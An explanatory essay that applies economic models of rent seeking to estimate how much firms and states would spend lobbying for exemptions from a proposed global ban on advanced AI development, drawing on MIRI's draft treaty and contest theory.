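# What lobbying for exemptions from a global AI ban would cost

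## What would firms and states lobby for under a global AI ban?

Under a global ban on advanced AI development, states would agree to stop firms, universities and governments from building AI systems beyond some limit. The ban would probably allow some exemptions, and an exemption is worth more the more strictly the ban binds everyone else. Economists call the pursuit of such privileges rent seeking, and have studied it since the late 1960s, at first in tariffs, monopolies and import licences. Their models offer a way to study how much firms and states would spend seeking exemptions from an AI ban, and how much of that spending would be wasted.

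Suppose a global ban lets one firm train a large new AI model but not its four rivals. (The figures here are invented.) The firm needs $7 billion a year from the model to cover its costs, including the return its investors could earn elsewhere. While all five firms sell similar models, competition keeps each one's revenue close to $7 billion. Once the ban stops the other four, the firm can raise its prices and take in $10 billion at the same cost. The extra $3 billion is a rent, meaning income or advantage above what its holder would need to stay in the activity. The ban on the firm's rivals created this rent, and customers pay it for a product that is no better than before.

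All five firms would like to be the one with the permission. Suppose it lasts a year and each firm spends $300 million trying to get it. This is rent seeking, which means spending resources to obtain or keep a rent instead of producing something. The losers do not get their money back, so the five together are out by $1.5 billion. Divide that total by the value of the rent and the result is the dissipation rate, here 50%. (Economists writing between 1967 and 1975 argued that it would tend towards 100%.)

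Only part of the $1.5 billion is wasted. Suppose $400 million goes to officials as bribes, $200 million pays for safety tests whose results other developers can use, and the remaining $900 million pays for the time of lawyers, lobbyists and engineers. The bribes are corrupt, but they are transfers, which move wealth from one party to another without using up resources. The $900 million is social waste, the part of rent-seeking spending that uses up real resources and yields nothing of value to others, because it produces submissions that nobody would want if there were no permission to win. It comes to 60% of the spending and 30% of the rent. These figures exclude the harm that follows if the permission goes to a firm that should not have it.

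### The MIRI draft

How anyone would get such a permission depends on the text of the ban. The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with commentary on most of them. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the articles instead limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

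Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. The upper limit is below what some firms had already used by 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model.

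Limits on computation would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Medium-scale training may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

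Existing models would be allowed to keep running, which would give their owners a rent even without an exemption. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train as of 2025. Their owners could keep selling access, while no newcomer could legally train a comparable model. Freely downloadable models would hold prices down, so the size of this rent is hard to guess. But the owners would have good reason to defend it, and to ask for more than the 10^23 FLOP of further training that the draft allows on an existing model.

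### Who could grant an exemption

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body has day-to-day authority, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Under these rules, an exemption, meaning permission to do what the ban forbids others to do, could take three forms, and a different party controls each.

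A carve-out is a clause that exempts a named use, sector or party from the ban. Article IV lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for medical uses, driverless cars, safety testing and anything else that the Director-General considers safe. Some of these could allow supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, and others could give medium-sized runs a presumption of approval. The article contains no test of what counts as safe, doesn't cap the number of carve-outs and sets no price for them. Lobbyists would go to the Director-General, and a firm with a large general model would have good reason to present it as a medical one. The decision stands unless Washington or Beijing objects, so a rival could block a carve-out by persuading either government. Both the applicant and its rivals would probably spend money on lobbying.

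The approval that Article IV requires for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP works as a licence, which permits one applicant to do something otherwise forbidden. The applicant's own government must report the run to the technical body, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve it in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. A firm would therefore lobby its own government first, but an American company would also need China's approval, and a Chinese company would need American approval. This gives the two governments a reason to swap approvals. If they did, firms would compete at home to have their own projects included in the swap. A firm that fears for its trade secrets would value the licence less because of the required disclosure.

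The third route is to define the banned activity narrowly enough to leave out a whole class of systems or developers. Several definitions are open to such lobbying. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex. The limit is 10^24 FLOP for new training but 10^23 FLOP for further training of an old model, so how a job is classified changes its limit tenfold. The line between restricted research and permitted applications depends on the phrase "general cognitive capabilities", whose meaning specialists could dispute for years.

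Anyone who wanted a definition changed would have to lobby technical staff. The Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions, and a Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, interprets and redraws the boundaries of restricted research. Article VIII allows the division to do so "in response to requests from researchers or organizations or Party members". This provision has legitimate uses, since a fixed definition would soon be out of date and would restrict some harmless work. But it also encourages firms and states to keep petitioning for changes. The petitioners would often be engineers, so their lobbying would be hard to tell apart from technical advice.

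The Director-General can also change the computation thresholds and research boundaries immediately, but only where inaction would pose a security risk, so this power would mainly be used to tighten the rules. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A firm shut out by an emergency change therefore needs only one Council member on its side for the change to lapse.

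Who would pay for the lobbying depends partly on who benefits from the exemption. A licence helps only its holder, while a narrow definition helps every developer it excludes from the ban, including those who contributed nothing, so each may be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. Existing licence holders would have reason to oppose a narrow definition, because their rent shrinks with every competitor who gets in. According to MIRI's summary of Article XIV, the technical body may update most definitions, subject to veto, and the members hold a review conference every three years. A firm could therefore lose an exemption it had won, and some of its spending would go towards keeping it.

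States would often lobby for military or strategic advantage instead of income. The biggest prize would be a seat on the Executive Council, which carries a veto. Scher and colleagues leave further membership to negotiation. The Council may cap the yearly production of AI chips, and it decides by consensus who may receive chipmaking equipment. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would want as few foreign inspectors as possible in their data centres, and Article VII permits less physical access at sensitive sites. According to the commentary, such differences could hurt the agreement if other members saw them as unfair. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, also needs consensus on the Council. Read literally, this rule lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil.

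### Where proposals for a ban stand

No binding global ban of this kind existed in December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will was missing. President Trump has since said, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Washington and Beijing did agree in September on a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the two official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

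The United Nations has not got much further. At the end of a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Two days earlier, talks on the much narrower subject of autonomous weapons had ended without binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

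The closest thing the leading American developers have to a common rule is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explained that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its commitments don't forbid any training runs, so there is no exemption to compete for. The accord may still matter later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and the text leaves open writing the measures into law. If that happens, the firms will have helped draft the definitions that bind them, and a narrow definition is probably easier to get at that stage than afterwards.

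In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a national ban in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and halt the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the general threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 operations, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. After the halt, companies would need government authorisation to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A firm seeking a licence or a more favourable threshold would thus need to persuade one American department, whereas the MIRI draft involves two rival governments. Neither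 chamber had moved the bill out of committee, and Sanders said he would revive it in the new Congress in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported.

### What an estimate needs

No global AI ban is in force, so any estimate of the cost of lobbying against one depends on terms that governments have not agreed. The most important input is the value of an exemption, which was $3 billion for one year in the example. In practice, that value would depend on how long the exemption lasts, how many others hold one, and what the holder must disclose to get it.

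Lobbying spending also depends on how many contestants there are and how unequal they are. Scher and colleagues name eight developers in their estimate of how many researchers work at the top AI companies, which gives a rough idea of how many firms might compete for a licence to train a large general model. An exemption for medical technology could attract far more applicants. Small firms competing against a giant might judge the attempt hopeless and save their money, so one giant and seven small firms would behave differently from eight equal ones.

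The number of contestants, how unequal they are, and how much their lobbying affects the outcome determine the dissipation rate. If inspectors only compare a firm's code with the approved list, lobbying them achieves very little. Lobbying is more likely to work on an official with the power to deem an activity safe.

The last input is the share of the spending that is waste rather than transfers or work useful to others. The social waste is the value of the exemption times the dissipation rate times that share. In the example, that is $3 billion × 0.5 × 0.6, or $900 million.

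## Why might a rent be turned entirely into waste?

The five AI firms competing for a $3 billion permission spent half of what it was worth, and part of that spending was useful to others. But the economists who began the study of rent seeking argued that contestants would spend the full value of the rent and that all of it would be wasted. Their argument begins with the standard textbook diagram of a monopoly.

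### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose several firms sell subscriptions to an AI model for $10 a month, which is also what a subscription costs to supply, and 100 million people subscribe. These figures are also invented. A ban then leaves a single seller, who raises the price to $15, and half the customers leave. The seller collects an extra $5 from each of the 50 million people who stay, or $250 million a month, which forms a rectangle on a graph of price against quantity. The lost sales form a triangle. The people who left valued the service at between $10 and $15, so they lose about $2.50 each, or $125 million a month in total.

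Until the 1960s, economists usually counted only the triangle as a cost to society and treated the rectangle as a transfer from customers to the seller. The triangle is very small when the price rise is small. If the seller charged $11 and kept 90 million subscribers, the rectangle would be $90 million and the triangle only $5 million. Economists who measured the triangles in actual industries put the loss from monopoly in the United States at less than a tenth of 1% of national product.

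Gordon Tullock began his 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, with the puzzle that the studies found "very small costs for practices that economists normally deplore". He answered that a monopolist has often paid for its position. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, illustrated this with a firm that would earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals left the industry, and could force them out by spending $99. The firm would spend the money and then show a profit of only $1, so anyone looking for monopoly in its accounts would find almost nothing. By the same reasoning, the AI firm would pay up to $250 million for each month without competitors.

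Tullock was mainly interested in firms that get such protection from governments, and compared them to thieves. Stealing a radio transfers wealth without destroying it. But because theft is possible, thieves put time and tools into stealing, and householders spend money on locks. In the same way, a firm might lobby for an exemption from an AI ban while its rivals paid to get the US or Chinese government to object.

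Not everyone accepts that locks are waste. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, calls them a prudent way to protect property, and cheaper than having the police guard every house around the clock. Tollison (2012) argues in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, a survey of the field, that a lock is wasteful only if the resources spent on it could feasibly be put to better use. Under an AI ban, some of the spending would similarly go on resisting bad exemptions. That spending would be unnecessary if no exemptions were available, but it may be worthwhile once others are lobbying for them.

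### Krueger's import licences

Anne Krueger made a similar argument in 1974 without knowing of Tullock's article, and she gave rent seeking its name. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* is about import licences, which resemble exemptions from a ban. When a government limits imports of a good, the good's price at home rises, and anyone with a licence can buy it abroad and sell it at the higher price.

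How people compete for licences depends on how the government hands them out. If it allocates them in proportion to factory size, firms build capacity they don't need. If it divides them among all applicants, too many small importers stay in business. If officials decide case by case, applicants travel to the capital, open offices there, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. The MIRI draft would leave exemptions to case-by-case decisions. A ban that shared out training permits by existing computing capacity would give developers a reason to build data centres and leave them idle.

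Krueger's model has two kinds of productive work, farming and distributing imports, and people choose whichever pays better. Suppose a farm worker produces $10 of food a day, and distributing one crate of imports takes one worker one day. Under free trade, distributors charge $10 a crate and earn the same as farmers. The government then issues licences for only 100 crates a day, and the charge rises to $15. Distributors with a licence now earn $15 a day, so people leave the farms to try for one. They keep leaving until 150 people are competing for $1,500, which brings the average income from trying back down to $10. Fifty of them distribute nothing, and the $500 of food they would have grown equals the entire rent of $5 on each of 100 crates.

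In this model the waste equals the rent, so Krueger could estimate the waste from the rents without observing it directly. The estimate is somewhat too high if each extra farm worker would produce less than the one before. For India in 1964, she put the rents from import licences, price controls, rationed credit and other sources at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences made up about 10.3 billion of this. She valued the licences at 75% of the value of the imports, whereas an official committee put them at between 100% and 500% of their face value.

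Krueger's figure for Turkey is larger and is based on better data. In a sample covering about a tenth of imports in 1968, the goods cost 1,443 million lira on arrival, including duties, and wholesalers charged 3,568 million for them. She allowed wholesalers a 50% markup for their normal costs and treated the remaining 1,404 million as the value of the licences. Extending this estimate to all imports gave a value of about 15% of gross national product, the country's total yearly output.

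Neither figure measures spending on rent seeking. Krueger thought it would be difficult or impossible to observe how competitive rent seeking was, and she equated the rents with the loss only "if one believes that there is competition for the rents". Later writers often left out this condition. Tollison, for example, reports her Indian result as the share of national product that rent seeking wasted. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, applied the same approximation to a wider set of controls and put the loss at 30–45% of national product for 1980–81. It is hard to believe that Indians used up a third or more of the country's output competing for permits. More likely, many holders got their permits for much less than they were worth.

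Krueger pointed out that forbidding an import completely might cost less than allowing a limited quantity, because a complete ban leaves no licences to compete for. Likewise, an exemption from an AI ban could do more harm than good, even if the exempted work is valuable, when competition for the exemption uses up more resources than the work is worth.

### Posner's ten firms

Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, turned this reasoning into a method for measuring the cost of monopoly. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a draft of an article published the following year, he imagines ten firms competing for a monopoly worth $1 million, each with an equal chance of winning. The firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, so each values its one-in-ten chance at $100,000.

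If each firm could compete for less than $100,000, competing would be profitable on average, and the firms would raise their spending or others would join. If it cost more than $100,000, they would lose money on average and some would drop out. Spending therefore settles at $100,000 each, or $1 million altogether. With *n* firms and a rent of *V*, each spends *V*/*n* and the total is always *V*. The dissipation rate is 100%. For the five AI firms competing for $3 billion, Posner's reasoning gives $600 million each instead of $300 million. (Tullock showed in 1980 that a small number of contestants may spend less than this.)

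The winner still profits, having paid $100,000 for something worth $1 million, while the nine losers have paid $900,000 between them for nothing. Posner thought this explained why the costs of monopoly had been so hard to find, since most of them lie in failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. The model also covers the costs of defending a monopoly. Tollison notes that contestants who expect to defend their prize will bid less for it at the start. For example, if a review conference could take away an exemption after three years, applicants would spend less on lobbying before the award because they would expect to lobby again at the review.

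Posner assumed that obtaining a monopoly is a competitive activity, so nobody expects to profit from it on average. He also assumed that its costs are constant, meaning that contestants can always hire more lawyers and lobbyists at the going rate. Counting all the spending as waste further requires assuming that it produces nothing valuable.

To estimate the cost of regulation, Posner collected studies of how far it had raised prices in six American industries. The increases ranged from 11% for milk to 67% for physicians' services. He put the total cost (rectangle plus triangle) at an average of about 20% of an industry's revenue. Regulated sectors produced 17% of national product, and he assumed half of their output came from markets like these six. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.7% of national product. Manufacturing and mining were a larger part of the economy, at 30%, but he assumed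 monopoly raised their prices by only 2%, so the cost came to 0.6% of national product.

The draft's figure for regulation is too low even by Posner's own method. Regulation had raised air fares, for example, to 66% above the competitive level, so the markup was 40% of what passengers paid. He put the triangle at half the rectangle, which adds 20%, for a total of 60%. The draft gives 20% because its formula subtracts the triangle instead of adding it. The published estimate was higher, at up to 3% of national product according to Tollison. Posner (1975) still called his estimates "highly tentative", and concluded that regulation probably costs society more than private monopoly does. That conclusion depends heavily on his guesses of one half and 2%.

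Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, applied the idea to private firms and found much larger losses. They studied 734 large American companies in 1963–66. Counting only lost sales, they estimated the loss at 4% of gross corporate product, which is the total output of companies. They then counted all advertising as spending on market power, and used after-tax monopoly profits to approximate what other firms spent trying to capture those profits. This raised the estimate to 13%, with less than one percentage point of the increase coming from monopoly profits and the rest from advertising. They admitted that counting all advertising as waste was extreme and called their use of profits a first approximation. Like Krueger and Posner, they inferred rent-seeking costs instead of observing them.

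### Would the assumptions hold for AI exemptions?

Full dissipation is a convenient assumption because it lets economists estimate what people spent pursuing a rent from the size of the rent, without having to measure the spending, which is hard. Tollison recommends it as a starting point, much as economists use perfect competition, but thinks it is more realistic to assume that contestants spend less than the rent is worth. He doubts they would keep spending more than it is worth, since officials could mislead them about their chances only once. He also cites the economists Dougan and Snyder, who argue that successful interest groups have strong reasons to turn rent-seeking costs into transfers. If they are right, the waste could be close to zero.

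Posner defended his assumption of competitive entry by pointing out that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence. Far fewer could make a serious bid for permission to train a large general AI model. An applicant would need many advanced chips and people who know how to use them, and the ban would make both harder to get. With so few possible rivals, the leading developers could expect to keep part of the rent. Krueger thought that restricting entry was generally the only way to prevent the waste, and that a government that did so would openly favour one group.

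But firms may compete earlier, to be among the few who can apply. If they expect a ban to favour developers with large data centres, they have a reason to build such centres before it begins. An exemption avoids this only if it depends on something that nobody can buy. Posner's example was labour unions that admitted only white workers or members' sons. Outsiders had no reason to spend money on getting in, because it would not have worked. An exemption for models trained before some past date would also give newcomers nothing to compete for, though if developers saw the date coming, they would rush to finish their models in time.

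Entry would be much easier for other exemptions. Hospitals, drug companies and small software firms could all ask for a medical exemption, and each could start with little more than a lawyer and a technical report. Posner's model probably fits such exemptions better than a licence for a very large training run.

The assumption of constant costs looks doubtful too, at least in the early years of a ban. Few people would understand both training code and the politics of getting approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Suppose one of them charges $2 million a year to work on an application and could earn $500,000 elsewhere. Society loses the $500,000 of other work, and the remaining $1.5 million is a transfer from the applicant to the lobbyist. Posner allowed for such cases in a footnote, but he saw little reason to think that the resources used to obtain monopolies would stay scarce in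 the long run. High fees would in time attract more engineers into lobbying, and society would lose the work they would have done elsewhere. His assumption might therefore be reasonable for a ban that lasted decades.

The weakest assumption is that the spending produces nothing useful. In Posner's own example, American regulators kept airline fares high, so airlines competed by offering better service until their costs had risen to match the fares. Passengers benefited from the better service, although it was worth less to them than it cost. Posner accepted that not all of his estimate for airlines was waste. Even a dinner for a regulator has some value to the regulator, and Tollison says to subtract that value from the cost.

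Lobbying over AI exemptions could have a more important by-product: information about which harmless programs the ban's definition of AI catches by mistake. The officials who apply the ban would not know all of them. A firm that spends money to win an exemption by proving its weather model harmless also helps to correct the rule, and other developers of weather models benefit without paying. In such cases some of the lobbying is worth having, and a ban that discouraged all of it would keep more harmless work illegal.

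The information's value depends on whether officials can trust it. Applicants have a strong incentive to leave out evidence that their system is dangerous, and officials may lack the staff to check. Rivals can supply some of the missing evidence because they gain if the application fails, but that also gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. If five firms each pay for a similar report on the same question, officials learn little from the last four.

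## How much of a rent is spent when the contestants are few?

Posner's result depends on free entry, which is unlikely for a licence to train a very large AI model. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001), Tullock calculated how much a fixed number of contestants would spend. The total can be less than the rent because "the average cost and marginal cost are not necessarily identical". A firm decides whether to spend another dollar based on what that dollar will bring in, which may be less than the average return on its spending.

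### Tullock's contest

Tullock modelled lobbying as a contest in which every contestant pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. In the simplest version, the lottery contest, each dollar of lobbying is like a raffle ticket, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose only two equal firms compete for the $3 billion permission, and each spends $1.5 billion, as Posner's reasoning implies. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so on average each breaks even. But if one firm cuts its spending to $1 billion, its chance falls only to 40%, which is worth $1.2 billion, so it now expects a profit of $200 million. The other firm has the same reason to cut. They stop at $750 million each, which together is half the rent. At that point, spending $50 million more would raise a firm's expected winnings by only about $48 million, and spending $50 million less would lower them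 by about $52 million. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own spending while the other's stays the same.

Each firm stops at $750 million because every extra ticket it buys makes the tickets it already holds less valuable. At that point, its dollars bring in $2 each on average, but the last one brings in only $1. With twenty firms, an extra ticket would mostly devalue other firms' tickets. The last dollar would then bring in almost as much as the average one, and the firms would spend nearly the whole rent.

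The general model replaces the raffle with a more flexible contest success function, which is the rule that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. If contestant *i* spends x_i, then

chance of winning = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent *r* is the decisiveness of the contest. A firm that spends twice as much as its only rival has a 59% chance of winning if *r* is 0.5, 67% if *r* is 1, as in a raffle, and 80% if *r* is 2. If *r* is zero, its chance is 50% whatever it spends.

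Finding the equilibrium takes one step of calculus. Call a firm's spending *x* and its chance of winning *p*. Differentiating the success function shows that another dollar raises *p* by r × p × (1 − p) / x. The firm keeps spending until this small gain in its chance, multiplied by the rent *V*, is worth exactly one dollar. Its spending is therefore r × p × (1 − p) × V. When *n* equal contestants all spend the same amount, each has a chance of 1/n, which gives

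spending by each contestant = r(n − 1)V / n²

total spending = r(n − 1)V / n

Dividing the total by *V* gives a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n. For the $3 billion permission, the results are:

| Contestants | Each spends if r = 1 | Dissipation rate if r = 1 | Dissipation rate if r = 0.5 | Highest r for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $750 million | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | $480 million | 80% | 40% | 1.25 |
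| 20 | $142.5 million | 95% | 47.5% | 1.05 |

As contestants join, each spends less but the total rises, and the dissipation rate approaches *r*. So Posner's 100% is what Tullock's model predicts for a raffle with very many contestants. If *r* is 0.5, the contestants never spend more than half the rent, however many there are. (The five AI firms that spent $300 million each behaved as the formula predicts for *r* = 0.625.)

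The last column of the table comes from each contestant's expected profit, which Corchón's survey of these models, *The theory of contests*, gives as V(n − r(n − 1))/n². The profit is negative when *r* exceeds n/(n − 1), and a firm that expects a loss would rather spend nothing. When *r* equals n/(n − 1), the contestants together spend the whole rent.

Economists have reasons beyond convenience for choosing this success function. Corchón reports Skaperdas's proof that it follows from a few simple requirements. Any spending must buy some chance of winning, and more spending must raise the spender's chance and lower everyone else's. The function must treat all contestants alike, and it mustn't matter whether they count their spending in dollars or euros. If one contestant withdraws, the relative chances of the others must stay the same.

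Corchón finds the final requirement debatable, and it could easily fail in a contest for an AI exemption. Suppose two American firms and one Chinese firm apply for a licence, and some officials are determined to choose an American firm. If one American firm withdraws, most of its support goes to the other American firm instead of being divided proportionally between the two remaining firms. Corchón also cites his work with Dahm, which derives success functions from the contestants' uncertainty about what kind of official will decide. They argue that Tullock's form is unlikely to arise this way with three or more contestants. So the formula is probably most reliable for two contestants, and less so for five or eight.

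### How far lobbying moves the decision

*r* depends on who decides and how. For a technical panel that only checks applications against published criteria, *r* is close to zero, because an applicant that spends twice as much gains hardly any advantage. *r* would be higher for a council that can choose any applicant, because extra lobbyists, campaign donations or promises of investment can sway it more easily.

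No such panel or council exists, so any value of *r* for it is a guess. If *r* were 0.2 for the panel and 1 for the council, five equal firms would spend $480 million in total on the panel and $2.4 billion on the council. The number of firms matters much less. Raising it from five to eight would increase spending on the council only to about $2.6 billion. (These figures leave out the basic cost of a proper submission, which applicants would pay even if *r* were zero.)

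A low *r* doesn't prove that a body is honest or competent. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, point out that the highest bidder may lose because the politician has other considerations or can't tell very well which bid is higher. A council that chose exemptions carelessly, or traded them for concessions on an unrelated dispute, could therefore have a low *r*. A careful panel could have a high *r* if it awarded its only licence to the applicant with the best safety evidence. A firm that could buy better evidence would then have a strong reason to outspend its rivals, and at least some of that spending would be useful.

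The number of officials also matters. Hillman and Long, in a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Public Choice*, note that rent seeking is easier in autocracies partly because there are fewer decision makers to influence. Under the MIRI draft, too, only the Director-General and the two governments with a veto would decide on carve-outs.

But easier lobbying does not always mean more spending. In Corchón's version of the formula, each unit of effort has a price, and this price cancels out of the total. If lobbyists halved their fees for everyone, firms would hire them for twice as many hours and pay the same amount. Total spending rises when *r* is higher, meaning that a firm gains more by outspending its rivals by a given proportion.

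In the contests described so far, a firm either wins the permission or gets nothing. The same success function can also describe contests in which each firm receives a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (2022) suggests that such share contests may be a better model for the distribution of pollution allowances. They might also suit a ban that divided a fixed amount of permitted computation among developers. If firms care only about the average result, the formula for total spending is the same for both kinds of contest.

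### When the highest spender always wins

If *r* is infinitely large, even a tiny lead in spending guarantees victory. The contest is then an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the prize but all bidders pay. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that equal contestants in such a contest spend the entire rent on average, even if there are only two.

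No fixed pair of bids is an equilibrium here. If both firms bid $1 billion for the $3 billion permission, either could add $1 million and win outright. If one bids less than the other, it will lose and would do better to bid nothing. But its rival could then win with a tiny bid, and the first firm would respond by bidding slightly more.

The firms therefore have to be unpredictable. Suppose one firm picks its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $3 billion equally likely. If its rival bids $1 billion, the rival has a one-in-three chance of winning $3 billion, which is worth $1 billion on average. A bid of $2 billion has a two-in-three chance of winning, which is worth $2 billion. Every bid up to $3 billion breaks even on average, so the rival can't do better than picking its bid at random in the same way. Each firm then bids an average of $1.5 billion, so together they spend an average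 of $3 billion, the full value of the prize.

With *n* contestants, the probability that a given firm bids no more than *x* is (*x*/*V*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Each firm bids *V*/*n* on average, so the average total is still *V*. Five firms would each spend $600 million on average, but half of their bids would be below $187.5 million. Some firms may also stay out, but as long as at least two compete, those that do together still spend the full rent on average.

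Posner's estimate can therefore hold even without free entry. Cutting the number of applicants to two would save nothing if the exemption always went to whoever spent the most.

A minimum cost of applying reduces total spending. Suppose two firms compete for a permission worth $3 billion, and neither has a chance unless it spends at least $1 billion on the required disclosures and tests. By Hillman and Samet's formula, the firms together spend about $2.67 billion on average, instead of $3 billion. Spending falls because both firms stay out one time in nine, and then nobody gets the permission. This also lowers the average value of what they win to about $2.67 billion, so they still spend all of it. Total spending is also lower when contestants dislike risk.

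Hillman and Samet expected their model to fit contests for a prize that goes whole to one winner, such as a monopoly or the site of a government facility, but not decisions in which politicians weigh the gainers against the losers and settle on a compromise. By this reasoning, an all-pay auction could describe a contest for a single training licence. It would be a poor description of a negotiation over a computation threshold, because developers and their opponents would each get part of what they wanted.

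Some contests reward persistence instead of the largest single effort. In a war of attrition, the contestants keep spending until all but one have given up, and the winner pays only as much as its last rival did. A dispute over an exemption might become a war of attrition if firms could appeal or reapply as often as they liked. Hillman and Samet note that equal contestants in such a contest also spend the whole rent on average.

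### Can contestants spend more than the prize is worth?

Tullock's formula seems to predict that contestants can together spend more than the rent is worth. If two firms compete and *r* is 3, each should spend three-quarters of the rent, for a total of 150%. Tullock printed such results in his 1980 tables, although he noted that they were inconsistent with an equilibrium. The idea of systematic overspending nevertheless kept reappearing in the rent-seeking literature.

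Under the formula, each firm spends $2.25 billion for a 50% chance at the $3 billion permission. That chance is worth $1.5 billion, so each firm loses $750 million on average and would be better off spending nothing. This happens because the formula only gives the amount at which spending slightly more or less doesn't help, which can still be worse than spending nothing. With two firms, it is worse whenever *r* exceeds 2. But both firms spending nothing isn't an equilibrium either, since one of them could then win the permission with a token bid.

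Baye and colleagues' 1994 article supplied the missing solution by showing that when *r* is above 2, two equal contestants have an equilibrium in which they choose their spending at random, as in the all-pay auction. In one of the article's examples, the prize is worth $3, bids are in whole dollars and *r* = 3. Each contestant bids nothing with probability 1/7, $1 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend about $2.57 on average, or 86% of the prize.

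Baye and colleagues also proved that, in any equilibrium, contestants together never spend more than the prize on average. A contestant can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so nobody accepts a negative average profit. The contestants' combined profit is the prize minus their total spending, so that spending can't exceed the prize on average. The proof doesn't depend on Tullock's success function, and it holds for any number of contestants who judge their chances correctly.

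Average spending can't be much below the prize either when *r* is above 2. If the prize is worth *Q* times the smallest bid increment, two equal contestants together spend at least 1 − 2/*Q* of it on average. When *Q* is 80, the rate is therefore between 97.5% and 100%, whereas the theoretical prediction used in an experiment with such a prize and *r* = 3 was 150%. If contestants can bid any amount, they spend the full prize on average. So with two equal firms, the dissipation rate rises in proportion to *r* until it reaches 100% at *r* = 2, and stays there.

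Overspending can still happen in a single contest. In the $3 example, both contestants bid $2 about 18% of the time, spending $4 in total. Baye and colleagues found in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (1997) that when the highest bidder always wins, two equal contestants spend more than the prize in exactly half of all contests. This is because two bids drawn evenly between zero and *V* have a total that is as likely to be above *V* as below it. The share of contests with overspending falls to about 0.44 as the number of contestants grows without limit.

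Two firms bidding in this way for the $3 billion permission would spend more than $4 billion between them about 22% of the time. Such spending in a single contest would therefore not show that the firms were irrational or that the permission was worth more than $3 billion. Similarly, a single contest with very little spending would be weak evidence that lobbying for exemptions is cheap.

### When the size of the lead decides

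In Tullock's function, what counts is the ratio between the contestants' efforts. A firm that spends $2 million against $1 million has the same chance as one that spends $2 billion against $1 billion. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that the difference between their efforts might decide instead. With two contestants, his formula is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rival's effort − own effort)))

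The constant *k* plays a role similar to that of *r* and determines how much a given lead raises a contestant's chance of winning. If *k* is 0.04 when effort is in millions of dollars, a lead of $10 million gives a firm a chance of about 60%, whether its rival spends nothing or $1 billion.

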